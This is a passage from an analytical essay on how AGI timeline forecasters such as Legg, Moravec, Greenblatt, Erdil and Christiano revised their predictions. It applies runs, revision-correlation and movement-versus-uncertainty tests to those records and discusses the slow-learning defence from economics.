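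The rise from 50% to 65% is bigger than it looks, because almost a year had passed without AGI. If Legg had spread his 50% evenly over the three years to the end of 2028, 15 or 16 points would have covered the months already past, and without other news he should have fallen to about 41%. Going from 41% to 65% takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about 2.7. He therefore revised more in 2026 than in the previous 14 years combined, judging by the log-normal forecast from his blog.

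### Moravec and the forecasts that people forget

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his forecasts on hardware before Kurzweil did, and he kept changing his dates. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) gives his own account of these dates. He estimated how many operations per second a brain performs and then when a machine of a given price could perform as many.

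| When he made the estimate | Operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, with an effort on the scale of the Moon landings | About 1984 |
| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, with funding like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

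Most of the shift in Moravec's forecast from 1984 to 2030 came from assuming a much cheaper computer. In 1974 he calculated that the cost of transistors was falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, raising the estimate for the brain from 1 trillion to 100 trillion operations adds ten years, and going from a project that costs a few billion dollars to a computer that costs $1,000 adds more than thirty. Together these two changes account for nearly all of the shift. Moravec had stopped expecting anyone to pay for a giant machine, though AI companies did begin to spend billions several decades later. He had not become much more pessimistic about technology.

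Hans Moravec's dates of 2010 and 2040 refer to different things, though critics sometimes treat them as a single forecast that moved. His 1988 book, *Mind Children*, predicted a $10 million supercomputer with the power of a brain before 2010. *Rise of the Robots* predicted a freely moving machine with the intellectual abilities of a human being by 2040. A fairer comparison starts with a claim that LibraryThing's page for *Mind Children* attributes to the book, that machines would reach human equivalence within forty years, or by about 2028. On that basis, his date moved 12 years later.

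The predicted supercomputer arrived on time. In 2004 a university linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second. The machine did not have human-level intelligence, because nobody knew what program to run on it. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, had argued in the 1970s that computers were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. The computers of the 1970s were almost certainly too slow, but he was right that hardware alone would not be enough.

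In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) make the same criticism of all arguments that predict AI from faster chips. Such an argument must also show that AI needs no new insights, and they found that this step was often missing. They examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts disagreed by decades, and about a third of their predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. Non-experts' predictions clustered in the same way. Fifteen of the 95 had failed by 2012, and these had looked just like the rest at the time they were made.

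Forecasters whose dates have passed either leave the discussion or pick new dates, so it is hard to know how impressed to be by those who remain. If twenty people in 2000 had each picked a year at random from 2005 to 2054, the chance that at least one picked a year from 2027 to 2031 would be 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If AGI then seemed close in 2026, that person would seem prescient, and few would remember the others.

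Survivorship can't explain everything. Kurzweil made his bet in public in 2002, and Legg wrote down a full distribution in 2009, so nobody selected them after the fact. They also gave reasons for their forecasts. According to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人* (2023), a Chinese news report on Legg's interview with Dwarkesh Patel, in 2001 Legg took from Kurzweil's book the claims that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. He held to them when, by his own recollection, most people thought AGI was 50 to 100 years away or would never come.

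But the two forecasts provide little more evidence than one would, since Legg got the central idea from Kurzweil. Moravec's date of about 2028 rests on the same trend in computing. The three similar dates mostly show that people who extend the same curve to the computing power of a brain get roughly the same date. The agreement would be striking if the forecasters had worked separately from different evidence.

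Apart from the dates, Legg's argument deserves more credit than Kurzweil's. Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, but today's leading systems learned mainly from enormous amounts of text. In 2009 Legg thought that computing power would soon stop being the obstacle, and guessed that within ten years researchers would have learned generative models powerful enough to do roughly what the brain's cortex does. He drew heavily on neuroscience and did not foresee language models as such, but the field recognisably moved in this direction. His guess is better evidence that he understood the problem than his unchanged date of 2028, and it gives other forecasters more to evaluate than a date alone.

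## Do other forecasters' records show the same pattern?

Kokotajlo attracts attention because he changed his dates so much, and Kurzweil because he seemed never to change his, so both are poor guides to how forecasters generally behave. Few people publish a forecast and later publish a revision, and among those who do, large changes get far more attention than small ones.

Suppose 100 forecasters all reason well, and each makes five revisions, each equally likely to move the date earlier or later. About three will move their dates earlier all five times. If commentators quote only those three, the whole group will seem to have reacted too slowly.

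*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), by the podcast host Rob Wiblin, opens with a reversal by the programmer Andrej Karpathy. In October 2025 Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later he wrote that a "powerful alien tool" was shaking his profession, but he gave no new date. In the first half of 2026, Wiblin moved his own forecast for AGI about one year earlier, and he thought this was typical of the people he reads.

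Fear of embarrassment also keeps people out of the sample. Matthew Barnett, later a researcher at Epoch AI, offered a public bet against short timelines in 2022. When he began to think he would lose, he worried that people would use the bet to say he had been deeply wrong. Forecasters with the same worry may avoid giving a number at all.

One remedy is to choose forecasters before anyone knows how their views will change. The 2023 dialogue between Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil comes close, because the three were notable for disagreeing, not for having revised their forecasts. By early 2025, Cotra and Erdil had both moved their forecasts earlier, while Kokotajlo still said 2027. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who commented on the dialogue afterwards, recalled that his timelines had been slightly shorter than Cotra's 13 years. He now put them at the geometric mean of her old 13 years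 and Kokotajlo's four, which is about seven years. Three of the four had therefore moved earlier and none later. The sample is tiny, and Greenblatt added himself to it, but nobody picked the other three for the size of their revisions.

### Ryan Greenblatt's reversal

Greenblatt's record is unusually easy to test because he has three times estimated the probability that AI research will be fully automated by the start of 2029. His estimate was 25% at the beginning of 2025, 15% that August and about 26% in March 2026.

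He first changed his forecast after GPT-5's release, by which time the exceptional progress he had thought plausible for 2025 had not come. Companies might have made such progress by greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and time horizons might then have reached eight hours by August. Redwood Research reported that progress was still faster than before, with time horizons doubling about every 135 days, compared with about every 185 days in 2024.

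For example, if he had thought the bigger jump was 25% likely, seeing it should have raised his probability to 55%, given that its absence lowered it to 15%. He also lowered his probability for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. Nearly eight months had passed, which explains at most about three points of the drop to 15% and two points of the drop to 45%.

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025), he examined Anthropic's official expectation of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. He took "powerful AI" to mean AI that could automate essentially all AI research, remote scientific work and most white-collar jobs done on a computer. He gave it about a 6% chance of arriving in time, and said the prediction would clearly have failed if AI could do none of these things by July 2027.

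He worked backwards from March 2027 to see what Anthropic's date required, using a compressed version of the events in *AI 2027*. Research engineers would have to work 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times as fast by June and five times as fast by September. AI would then have to automate their work entirely by December. But on METR's trend, AI would only be able to do 16-hour tasks with 50% reliability by the end of 2026.

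The evidence since then is mixed. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, the best models often completed tasks that take people 12 to 24 hours, so they had roughly reached the trend's year-end value months early. In April, Anthropic's employees reported an engineering speed-up that was ahead of Greenblatt's schedule, but METR's estimate of the speed-up for developers in early 2026 was far behind it.

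Greenblatt's largest change came in February and March 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he said his probability for the end of 2028 had almost doubled, from 15% to just under 30%. Some of the increase came from using an easier milestone, the point at which an AI company would do better to fire all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. For full automation, where losing those researchers would slow progress by only about 5%, his probability rose from 15% to perhaps 26%, which doubles the odds.

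He had underestimated how well AI would do on large software projects that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He had expected time horizons on such projects to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they now seemed to be around 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100. In his own experiments, AI systems completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful human work on each of two large projects, though the code was low quality.

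Greenblatt wrote that his mistake was overlooking that AI benefits in two ways when its work is easy to check. An AI company can train a model on tasks that a computer can grade, and the model can then write its own tests and correct its work until it passes them, so a few bad decisions don't ruin a long project. Greenblatt did not conclude that AI was about to automate AI research, because much of it needs expensive experiments or good judgment. He thought AI's judgment was still poor in many fields and was improving more slowly than its other abilities.

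One of his footnotes describes a revision whose direction a sound forecaster could have expected. He had long thought that each doubling of the time horizon would eventually become easier than the one before. On easily checked software tasks, this seemed to have begun somewhat earlier than his median. But he pointed out that his timelines would have shortened even if it had begun exactly at his median, because he had been allowing for many ways progress could be much slower, and a start at the median would have ruled some of them out.

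Greenblatt's net change over these 14 months was about one point. Without any news, his 25% would have fallen as time ran down, to 19% if he had spread it evenly over the four years, so the evidence as a whole favoured earlier automation. But he also calls his estimates unstable. In the week before publishing, he had moved his forecast moderately later just from thinking about the question more, so a change of one point is well within the noise.

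### The shift towards later dates in 2025

Greenblatt was one of many people who moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that the median date for AGI on Metaculus, where anyone can enter a forecast, went from July 2031 to November 2033 during the year. The passage of time would explain perhaps a year of that shift. Some of it may also reflect changes in who was forecasting, since the participants vary from month to month, but the median includes many people who would never write an essay about changing their minds.

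Wiblin thought two discoveries had caused most of the shift. Companies had trained models to reason about mathematics and code, hoping this would also make them good at messier jobs such as organising an event, but it mostly did not. He also believed that much of the improvement had come from letting models think for longer, which costs money every time someone asks a question.

By July 2026 he had largely withdrawn the second reason. A Redwood Research analysis of METR's tasks had found that AI cost around 3% as much as a person doing the same work, and that this share did not rise with task length. Part of his move towards earlier dates in 2026 therefore corrected a mistake from the previous year.

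### Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil

Barnett and Erdil are a useful check because both have argued against very short timelines. In 2022, Barnett bet that AI would not reach a list of milestones by 2026 or, in a longer version of the bet, by 2030. One milestone was a high score on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. After a Google model far outscored all earlier models on MATH, he lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030.

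Barnett's median date for AGI moved by only a few years. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as difficult until he downloaded the problems and found that many were routine. The previous record of 6.9% had also come from a version of GPT-2, by then an old and small model, so it was weak evidence of what larger models could do. He concluded that he had misjudged the test more than he had misjudged AI. One person replied that if existing models had so much untapped ability, that was a reason to expect AGI sooner. Barnett answered that he had already believed they could solve simple problems, and had moved his date only because the new model also solved some slightly harder ones.

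That seems a fair defence of the small revision. It doesn't excuse the bet, since he could have looked at the problems before making it.

Barnett's forecast for economic growth of 30% a year also moved earlier by decades. His first informed guess was late in the 21st century. By spring 2025, some years later, his median was 20 years or slightly more from then, as he told Erdil in *Disagreements on AGI timelines* (Erdil and Barnett). Even with cheap AI that matched people at everything, he was only 70% to 80% sure that growth would get that high. He expected that in about 10 to 15 years, growth would exceed 5% a year for several years running.

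Erdil's forecast moved in the same direction, from a much later starting point. In November 2023 he expected AI to take 40 years to be able to do every job that a person could do remotely. In early 2025 he said 30, which moved his date from about 2063 to about 2055. His estimate had fallen by ten years, although the title of *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), a podcast episode in which he appeared with his colleague Tamay Besiroglu, suggests that it had not changed.

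His main reason was revenue. In the dialogue he had imagined a single AI company earning about $30 billion a year after ten years. By 2025 he expected the leading companies to reach between $30 billion and $100 billion a year in 2028 or 2029. The lower end of that forecast was still too slow, because Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion in May 2026, according to Wiblin. He had also expected AI to take about twice as long as it did to approach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

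Erdil shortened his main forecast by only a quarter, even though events he had expected to take ten years were on course to take three to five. He explained that he had been wrong about revenue and mathematics but not about the abilities he thinks matter most for the economy, such as carrying out a long plan and adapting when something goes wrong. An AI playing Pokémon, for example, could describe exactly how to leave a cave and still take 72 hours to do it. This is a coherent reason for a small revision. But Erdil also called revenue the most informative evidence he had seen, and by that standard the 2026 revenue figures are a reason to revise his forecast again.

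Barnett asked Erdil whether he had ever moved his forecast significantly later in the past three years. If every revision had gone one way, Barnett suggested, Erdil should perhaps "update all the way" and adopt Barnett's forecast, or even Kokotajlo's. Erdil was not sure he had revised often enough to reveal a bias. Before he knew much about AI, he might have said that 30% economic growth was 200 years away, but that was a guess based on economic history. Barnett suggested that the two had started with different views and responded to the same evidence in the same way.

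Their exchange also shows a weakness in the slogan. A forecaster can't move "all the way" without a date to move to, and Erdil could not adopt Kokotajlo's date unless he thought Kokotajlo was right. Several revisions in one direction may suggest that the next should be larger, but not how much larger.

### Paul Christiano

In a 2023 interview, Paul Christiano, who led work on language model alignment at OpenAI and later joined the US government, gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. The summary of Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* calls these his timelines but does not define the event he was forecasting.

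In March 2026 he wrote, in a passage Wiblin quotes, that the world was "around the 90th percentile" of his timelines from 2019 and 2021. He presumably meant that AI had advanced about as quickly as in the fastest tenth of the futures he had imagined. This should happen to a well-calibrated forecaster about one time in ten, so it is at most a mild forecasting failure.

He added that transformative AI within one to four years was consistent with existing trends. Without any news, his 15% probability for 2030 should have fallen to around 10% by then, but his tone suggests a much higher number. He had clearly moved his forecast earlier, though nobody else can calculate by how much, because "consistent with" is not a probability.

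### Forecasts that stay the same distance away

Unlike Cotra and Kokotajlo, some forecasters keep the waiting time fixed, so their predicted date moves later every year. Elon Musk, for example, said in nearly every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away.

A rolling forecast becomes less reasonable the longer it has rolled compared with the wait it predicts. If a forecaster says "a year away" every year and means a 50% chance within a year, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.5^10, or about one in 1,000. If another forecaster says "30 years away" and means a 50% chance within 30 years at a constant yearly rate, the chance that ten years pass without the event is 79%. A decade without the event is therefore strong evidence against the first forecaster's estimates but very little evidence against the second's.

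This makes long rolling forecasts hard to test, including the forecasts of about 20 years that Armstrong and Sotala found to be common. If the forecast is sound, someone who says "20 years" throughout a 40-year career has a 75% chance of seeing the event happen in that time, but few people keep a record for that long.

Amodei forecast two to three years in 2023 and again in 2025, so his predicted date moved later once. Since then, Anthropic has kept to early 2027 in its official statements, which makes its forecast easier to score. If the company postpones the date once early 2027 arrives, others can use Greenblatt's definition to judge whether the original prediction failed.

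### The additional records together

| Forecaster | Period | Forecast | Change | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Late 2023 to early 2025 | AGI, compared with Cotra and Kokotajlo | Earlier: just under 13 years away to about 7 | Fast benchmark progress; OpenAI's reasoning models |
| | January to August 2025 | Full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 | Later: 25% to 15% | No exceptional jump in 2025 |
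| | August 2025 to March 2026 | The same | Earlier: 15% to about 26% | Surprising success on large, easily checked software projects |
| Barnett | 2022 | AGI | Earlier by a few years | Harder MATH problems solved |
| | Some years before 2025 to 2025 | Growth of 30% a year | Earlier: late 21st century to about 2045 | None |
| Erdil | November 2023 to early 2025 | AI able to do all remote jobs | Earlier: about 2063 to 2055 | Mainly AI companies' revenue |
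| Christiano | 2019 and 2021 to March 2026 | Transformative AI | Earlier, by an unstated amount | Signs that rapid progress could start soon |
| Metaculus | 2025 | AGI | Later: July 2031 to November 2033 | None; Wiblin blames limits of reasoning models |
| Wiblin | January to July 2026 | AGI | Earlier by about one year | Useful agents, revenue, faster research and lower costs than he had thought |

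Over periods of several years, all the individuals here moved their forecasts earlier, including the two who had argued against short timelines. The choice of famous cases therefore doesn't fully explain why Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland's early revisions were toward earlier dates, though it may explain why those revisions were so large. Nobody else in the table is known to have moved as far as Kokotajlo did between 2018 and 2022, and Erdil still expected to wait 30 years.

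Over shorter periods, the forecasters' dates often moved together, later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. These forecasters read the same results and each other's work. Cotra, like Kokotajlo, drew on Greenblatt's reasoning, and wrote that she deferred heavily to him and people like him. Claude Opus 4.6 was one reason that Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project both moved their dates earlier within a few weeks of each other. Adding Greenblatt's record to the others' therefore provides much less new evidence than adding an independent forecaster's would.

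## Do the records move one way more than chance or sound learning allows?

Statisticians and economists have devised tests to distinguish slow reasoning from luck and sound learning, and four of these tests can at least be tried on AGI forecasts. The results for AGI forecasters below are this report's own calculations from their published numbers, and anyone can redo them with a calculator.

### Counting directions

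The simplest test is to count the revisions in each direction, regardless of their size. In the AI Futures Project's published list, Kokotajlo's median changed eight times between 2018 and January 2026, moving earlier four times and later four times. His revisions therefore show no overall tendency in either direction.

The order is more striking, because his four moves to earlier dates all came before his four moves to later dates. Eight such moves can be ordered in 70 ways, and only two of those orders keep each kind together. In a runs test, which treats every order as equally likely, the chance of getting one of those two is 2 in 70, or about 3%.

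This 3% is below the 5% threshold many scientists use for taking a result seriously, but it depends on how one counts the changes. Kokotajlo's last three changes, all made within a year, took him from 2028 to the end of 2029, then to "around 2030", then to December 2030. The last two may be little more than changes of phrasing. If all three count as one change, there are 15 possible orders and the chance rises to 2 in 15, or 13%. His November 2020 entry was about a "point of no return" rather than AGI, and leaving that out as well raises the chance to 2 in 10, or 20%.

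Adding 2026 doesn't settle the matter. If the updates of April, August and November each count as a move earlier for Kokotajlo, his record is four moves earlier, then four later, then three earlier. Chance would produce an order at least this clumped in 11 of 330 arrangements, again about 3%. With the three late changes merged, the figure is 9 of 36, or 25%.

Lifland's first five changes all moved the forecast earlier. If a fair coin decided the direction of each change, the other four would match the first 1 time in 16. But that figure makes the run look rarer than it should, because the count was stopped at five after seeing that the next change went the other way. In seven tosses of a fair coin, a run of five or more turns up somewhere 1 time in 8.

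The result for his record also depends on how a rounded date is read. He gave "2035" in November 2025 and "January 2035" two months later. If those are the same forecast, he moved earlier five times and then later twice, and the runs test gives 2 in 21, or 10%. If "2035" meant the middle of the year, he then moved about six months earlier, and the test gives 8 in 28, or 29%.

Even without these problems, a fair coin would be the wrong comparison, because a sound forecaster's credence can be more likely to rise than to fall if the falls are larger. If each revision has a two-thirds chance of going earlier, five in a row will all go earlier 13% of the time, compared with 3% for a fair coin. Conservation of expected evidence doesn't apply to medians, so they are even less constrained.

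Asking forecasters for their mean dates wouldn't fix the test. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any sequence of expected values, there is some situation in which a sound reasoner would very probably produce it. For example, a forecaster might see a 95% chance each year that her mean date will move two years earlier and a 5% chance that it will move 38 years later. These possible moves cancel out on average, but she still has a 60% chance of moving earlier ten times in a row. Dates have no upper limit, so a rare, very large move later can balance a long series of small moves earlier. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 100%, so the other tests work better with them.

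### How far a credence rose

A sound forecaster should assign at most a 1 in k chance that her credence will ever reach k times its current level. This sets an upper limit on how likely each of the following rises was, judged at its starting date.

| Forecaster | Starting credence | Later credence | Highest chance a sound forecaster could have given the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 15% by 2036, in 2020 | 35%, in 2022 | 43% |
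| Kokotajlo | 30% by 2040, in 2018 | At least 76%, in early 2026 | 39% |
| Lifland | About 20% by 2036, in July 2022 | At least 50%, in January 2026 | 40% |
| Lifland | A little over 10% by 2036, in 2021 | At least 50%, in January 2026 | About 20% |

None of these is remarkable. The least likely is Lifland's rise from his 2021 forecast, but that forecast was for transformative AI, so part of the rise may come from the change of target. His median in April 2025 was 2031, so his credence for 2036 was probably well above 50% by then, which would push the figure for this rise somewhat below 20%. (Kokotajlo's 76% is his probability for January 2037, so his probability for 2040 must be at least that high.)

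Kokotajlo's record looks ordinary here, even though his median moved by about 40 years, because he hadn't thought early dates very unlikely. When his median was 2070, he still gave a 30% chance to the next 22 years, and things with a 30% chance happen often.

The test also can't give a statistically significant result for someone who starts that high. Credence can't exceed 100%, so even if a forecaster goes from 30% to complete certainty, the limit is still 30%. The limit can fall below the usual 5% threshold only if she begins below 5%. The test is therefore much better at catching people who once dismissed AGI than people who were unsure about it.

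### Whether one revision predicts the next

Suppose that whenever a forecaster raises her probability by 10 points, she tends to raise it by another 4 at the next revision. She could have noticed this and gone up by 14 straight away. The economist William Nordhaus made this the basis of a test. According to Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, revisions of an efficient forecast shouldn't correlate with earlier revisions of it. In its simplest form, the test estimates b in

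next revision = a + b × last revision + error

For a sound forecaster, b should be zero. If b is above zero, she is taking in news a bit at a time, and if it is below zero, she tends to revise too far and then move back.

Nordhaus applied tests of this kind to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 cases. Since experts in other fields have often revised in a predictable direction, the charge that AGI forecasters revise too slowly is worth taking seriously even before looking at their forecasts.

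The AGI records are much too short for the test. With n pairs of successive revisions, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 1/√n, positive or negative. Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 with reasonable confidence takes around 85 pairs. Kokotajlo's eight changes give only seven, so a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.75 to be distinguishable from chance.

His early revisions were also so large that they outweigh the rest. Multiplying each change, in years, by the next one gives seven products that add up to about 422, and 400 of that comes from a single pair, the falls from 2070 to 2050 and from 2050 to 2030. Two of those three dates are rough inferences from probabilities, and the third is for a different event. Any correlation calculated from these revisions therefore reflects how the AI Futures Project filled in his early record.

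Greenblatt's record is easier to interpret because he gave probabilities for the same event and deadline three times. His credence in full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 fell by 10 percentage points and then rose by 11. A forecaster who absorbed news too gradually would tend to revise in the same direction each time, so the reversal points against that explanation, though one pair of revisions proves nothing.

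Even with a longer record, ordinary correlation tests could mislead, because they assume that the typical step stays the same size. Credences tend to move in smaller steps near 0 or 100% than near 50%. Augenblick and Rabin simulated 100 sequences of sound beliefs and found that a standard correlation test wrongly classified them as unsound 67% of the time. Some versions of the test correct for this, but anyone who uses a spreadsheet's correlation function may well judge sound forecasts to be unsound.

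### Comparing movement with uncertainty

People who change their minds a lot should, on average, end up more certain. If they keep moving back and forth without getting closer to an answer, they are probably reacting to things that aren't informative. Augenblick and Rabin turned this idea into a test. For a credence p that changes to p′, they define

movement = (p′ − p)²

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

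Uncertainty is greatest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and is zero at 0 and 100%. For a sound forecaster, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. The excess, meaning movement minus the fall in uncertainty, simplifies to

excess = (2p − 1) × (p − p′)

Since she expects p′ to equal p on average, she expects the excess to be zero.

When Cotra raised her forecast from 15% to 35%, her movement was 0.2², or 0.04. Her uncertainty was 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.13 before and 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23 afterwards, so it rose by 0.10. The excess is 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14.

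That positive number means nothing by itself. Suppose that in 2020 she had seen a 3 in 7 chance of going up to 35% and a 4 in 7 chance of learning that transformative AI by 2036 was impossible. Those expectations would be sound, because they average to 15%. The rise would produce an excess of 0.14 and the fall an excess of −0.105, which cancel when weighted by their probabilities. Anybody who starts below 50% and rises will show a positive excess, however sound their reasoning. The test is informative only when there are many revisions and their positive and negative excesses fail to cancel.

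For a single forecast followed until the event is settled, Augenblick and Rabin derive a limit on total movement. Someone who starts at 15% and reasons soundly has at most a 5% chance of accumulating more than about 1.95. Cotra's revision contributed 0.04, so she would need around 49 revisions of that size to exceed the limit. (The limit is cautious. The true cut-off is probably a good deal lower, but nowhere near 0.04.)

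A single record can be evidence against a forecaster if it moves too much, but not if it moves too little, which is what one would expect from somebody who reacts slowly. A forecaster who starts at 50% and climbs to certainty in 50 steps of one point each has a total movement of 50 × 0.01² = 0.005, a fiftieth of the 0.25 that a sound forecaster starting at 50% should expect on average. She looks slow, but she could still be sound if at each step there was a small chance of news that would have sent her to zero. In that case, half of all such forecasters would make the whole climb. No single record can rule this out, however long it is.

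The comparison works better with many records. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when total movement across them is at least 3. The probabilities given so far for Cotra, Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland show a total movement of about 0.3, and some of those figures are only lower limits. AGI forecasters would need to publish about ten times as much movement for the test to be worth running. Gaps in the records don't prevent the test, because movement and the fall in uncertainty should match on average even if a forecaster reports only occasionally.

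Augenblick and Rabin's own datasets were enormous by comparison.

| Source of the probabilities | Size | Movement compared with the fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting world events, 2011 to 2014 | 593,218 forecasts by 3,408 people about 291 events | 20% too high |
| An algorithm predicting baseball games, 2006 to 2010 | 926,083 changes over 11,753 games | 7% too low |
| Prices on the betting exchange Betfair | About 7.4 million changes over 286,257 events | 5% too high |

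The volunteers changed their minds too much, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that forecasters are generally slow to do so. This tendency also seems to have been a lasting trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

This finding and Nordhaus's can both be right, since a person can overreact to each piece of news and still take it in over several steps. The findings may also differ because an average of many forecasts can be slow to reflect news even if no individual forecaster is, as people hear or accept the same news at different times. Economists have found that average forecasts tend to react too little to news and individual forecasters too much, although interest rates are an exception. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland are individuals, so experience from other fields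 gives no clear reason to presume they were slow.

No record of AGI forecasts is complete yet, and even a large collection of complete records might not be enough to detect forecasters who update slightly too slowly. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, forecasters gave each piece of evidence somewhat too little weight. With 30 complete records, the movement test detected this error 25% of the time and a correlation test detected it 8% of the time. With 100 records, those rates rose to 63% and 14%. A simple test for drift in one direction stayed at 8%, barely above its 5% false alarm rate.

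### Shared evidence and shared friends

We can't combine these short records by multiplying their probabilities, because the forecasters were not independent. If three forecasters each had a run with a 1 in 16 chance, the chance of all three runs would be 1 in 4,096 if they were independent, but still 1 in 16 if two of them had copied the third.

These forecasters also influenced one another, roughly in a circle. Cotra thanked Kokotajlo in 2022 for discussing how a model trained only on short tasks might be transformative, which was part of her case for an earlier date. Lifland suspects he was still absorbing Cotra's revision when he moved from 2050 to 2038, some time before January 2024. A year later, an argument that Lifland and Jurkovic developed persuaded Kokotajlo to move from 2027 to 2028. Kokotajlo moved again that August after talking to Greenblatt, to whom Cotra also defers.

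Lifland attributes another of his revisions, from 2038 to 2035, at least partly to spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. That may have been reasonable, since they could have known things he didn't. But in that case his revision reflects their evidence, and treating it as independent of theirs would count the same evidence twice.

Cotra worried about this sort of pressure in 2022. Most of her friends already expected AI soon, and she constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early, though most people outside her circle would have called them too early. She also saw an opposing incentive to revise slowly, because a big revision makes a forecaster's earlier view look less reasonable. She wasn't sure what to do about either pressure.

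Even forecasters who never spoke to each other would have seen the same releases, such as GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A standard formula shows how much shared evidence matters. If n forecasters' revisions have an average correlation of r with each other, together they are worth about

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

independent forecasters. Five people whose revisions correlate at 0.7 are worth about 1.3. Nobody has measured the real correlation for AGI forecasters, but given how often they cite one another, 0.7 doesn't seem far-fetched.

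Augenblick and Rabin faced the same problem with their volunteers, and allowed for it by treating forecasts about the same event as related. But they had 291 events, while the AGI forecasters are all forecasting more or less the same event.

Forecasters may have been right to move together. If a new model is evidence of faster progress, everyone paying attention should move their forecast earlier. Ten forecasters all moving earlier is therefore much weaker evidence of a common fault than it appears.

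### The slow-learning defence

If someone collected enough data and found that AGI forecasters' revisions were predictable from their earlier ones, the best defence of the forecasters would come from economics, where professionals have failed tests of this kind for decades. From 1981 to 2019, for example, year-ahead forecasts of the interest rate on three-month US government debt were too high by an average of 0.7 percentage points, and the errors tended to repeat from one quarter to the next.

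Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2022) argue in *Learning About the Long Run* that these forecasters could have been reasoning soundly. The usual tests of whether forecasters use their information properly also assume that they already know the process that generates the data, down to the exact numbers. Nobody knows it that precisely for interest rates, and a forecaster who has to learn it over time will make errors that look predictable in hindsight.

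A small example shows how. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2020 thinks AGI is 80 equal steps away. Her best guess is that the field takes two steps a year, so she expects AGI in 2060. She knows this guess could be wrong in either direction, and thinks three steps a year just as likely as one. Progress in any single year is noisy, so one good year may be luck. She therefore gives her starting guess as much weight as three years of data:

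estimated steps per year = (3 × 2 + total steps observed) ÷ (3 + years observed)

The table gives her expected date at the start of each year, if progress in every year happens to match the true rate.

| Start of | Date if the true rate is 3 steps a year | Date if the true rate is 1 step a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2060 | 2060 |
| 2021 | 2055 | 2066 |
| 2022 | 2052 | 2070 |
| 2023 | 2051 | 2074 |
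| 2024 | 2050 | 2077 |
| 2025 | 2049 | 2079 |

In the fast world she moves her date earlier five times running, with the largest move first, and after five years her date is still later than 2046, when AGI will arrive. Each year she also underestimates the next year's progress. In 2020 she had no way of knowing which world she was in, so a critic looking back would be wrong to say that she should have moved all at once. In the other world, the same method would have moved her date later five times running. At every point her estimate was unbiased given what she knew, and she expected her next revision to be zero on average.

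In this example she learns fairly quickly, because there is only one thing to learn. The forecasters in Farmer and colleagues' model have a harder task. The interest rate is the sum of a lasting part and a temporary part, and nobody sees the two separately. When the rate rises, the forecasters have to judge how much of the rise will fade. They also don't know how much of the variation is lasting in general, or how long a temporary change takes to die away. Several combinations fit the recent data about equally well but imply very different forecasts for the distant future, so they learn little from each new figure.

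Farmer and colleagues started their simulated forecasters in 1951 with the belief that most changes in interest rates would fade. That belief was sensible, since the United States had spent most of its past on a gold or silver standard, with fairly stable rates. Rates then climbed for three decades and fell for nearly four. The simulated forecasters kept predicting a return to normal, and made much the same errors as real forecasters.

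Simulations tested whether the starting beliefs were responsible, with 500 runs for each of three cases. Forecasters who began by expecting changes to be shorter-lived than they were repeated their errors and seemed to react too little to news. Those who began by expecting changes to last too long seemed to overreact. Neither pattern appeared when starting beliefs were centred on the truth. The forecasters updated correctly in all three cases, but in the first they were still well short of the truth after almost 70 years.

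They couldn't have used their past errors to do better, either. Those errors were already part of the data from which they were learning.

After GPT-3 in 2020, AGI forecasters similarly had to judge whether AI had entered a lasting period of faster progress or a boom that would fade, as earlier booms had. A forecaster who took the field's history seriously would have leaned towards expecting it to fade, and given up that view gradually. If the boom lasted, her dates would have moved earlier again and again. Since everyone had the same history to learn from, many sound forecasters would have made the same error at the same time.

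This defence can excuse almost anyone. Farmer and colleagues searched for the starting beliefs that best reproduced the errors. They then argued that those beliefs were reasonable because they were broad and fitted the history before 1951. They also showed that somewhat broader beliefs would have changed the typical size of the errors by less than 1%. Anyone judging an AGI forecaster can likewise always find some starting belief that makes her record look sound. That belief is a much better excuse if she wrote it down beforehand, with her reasons.

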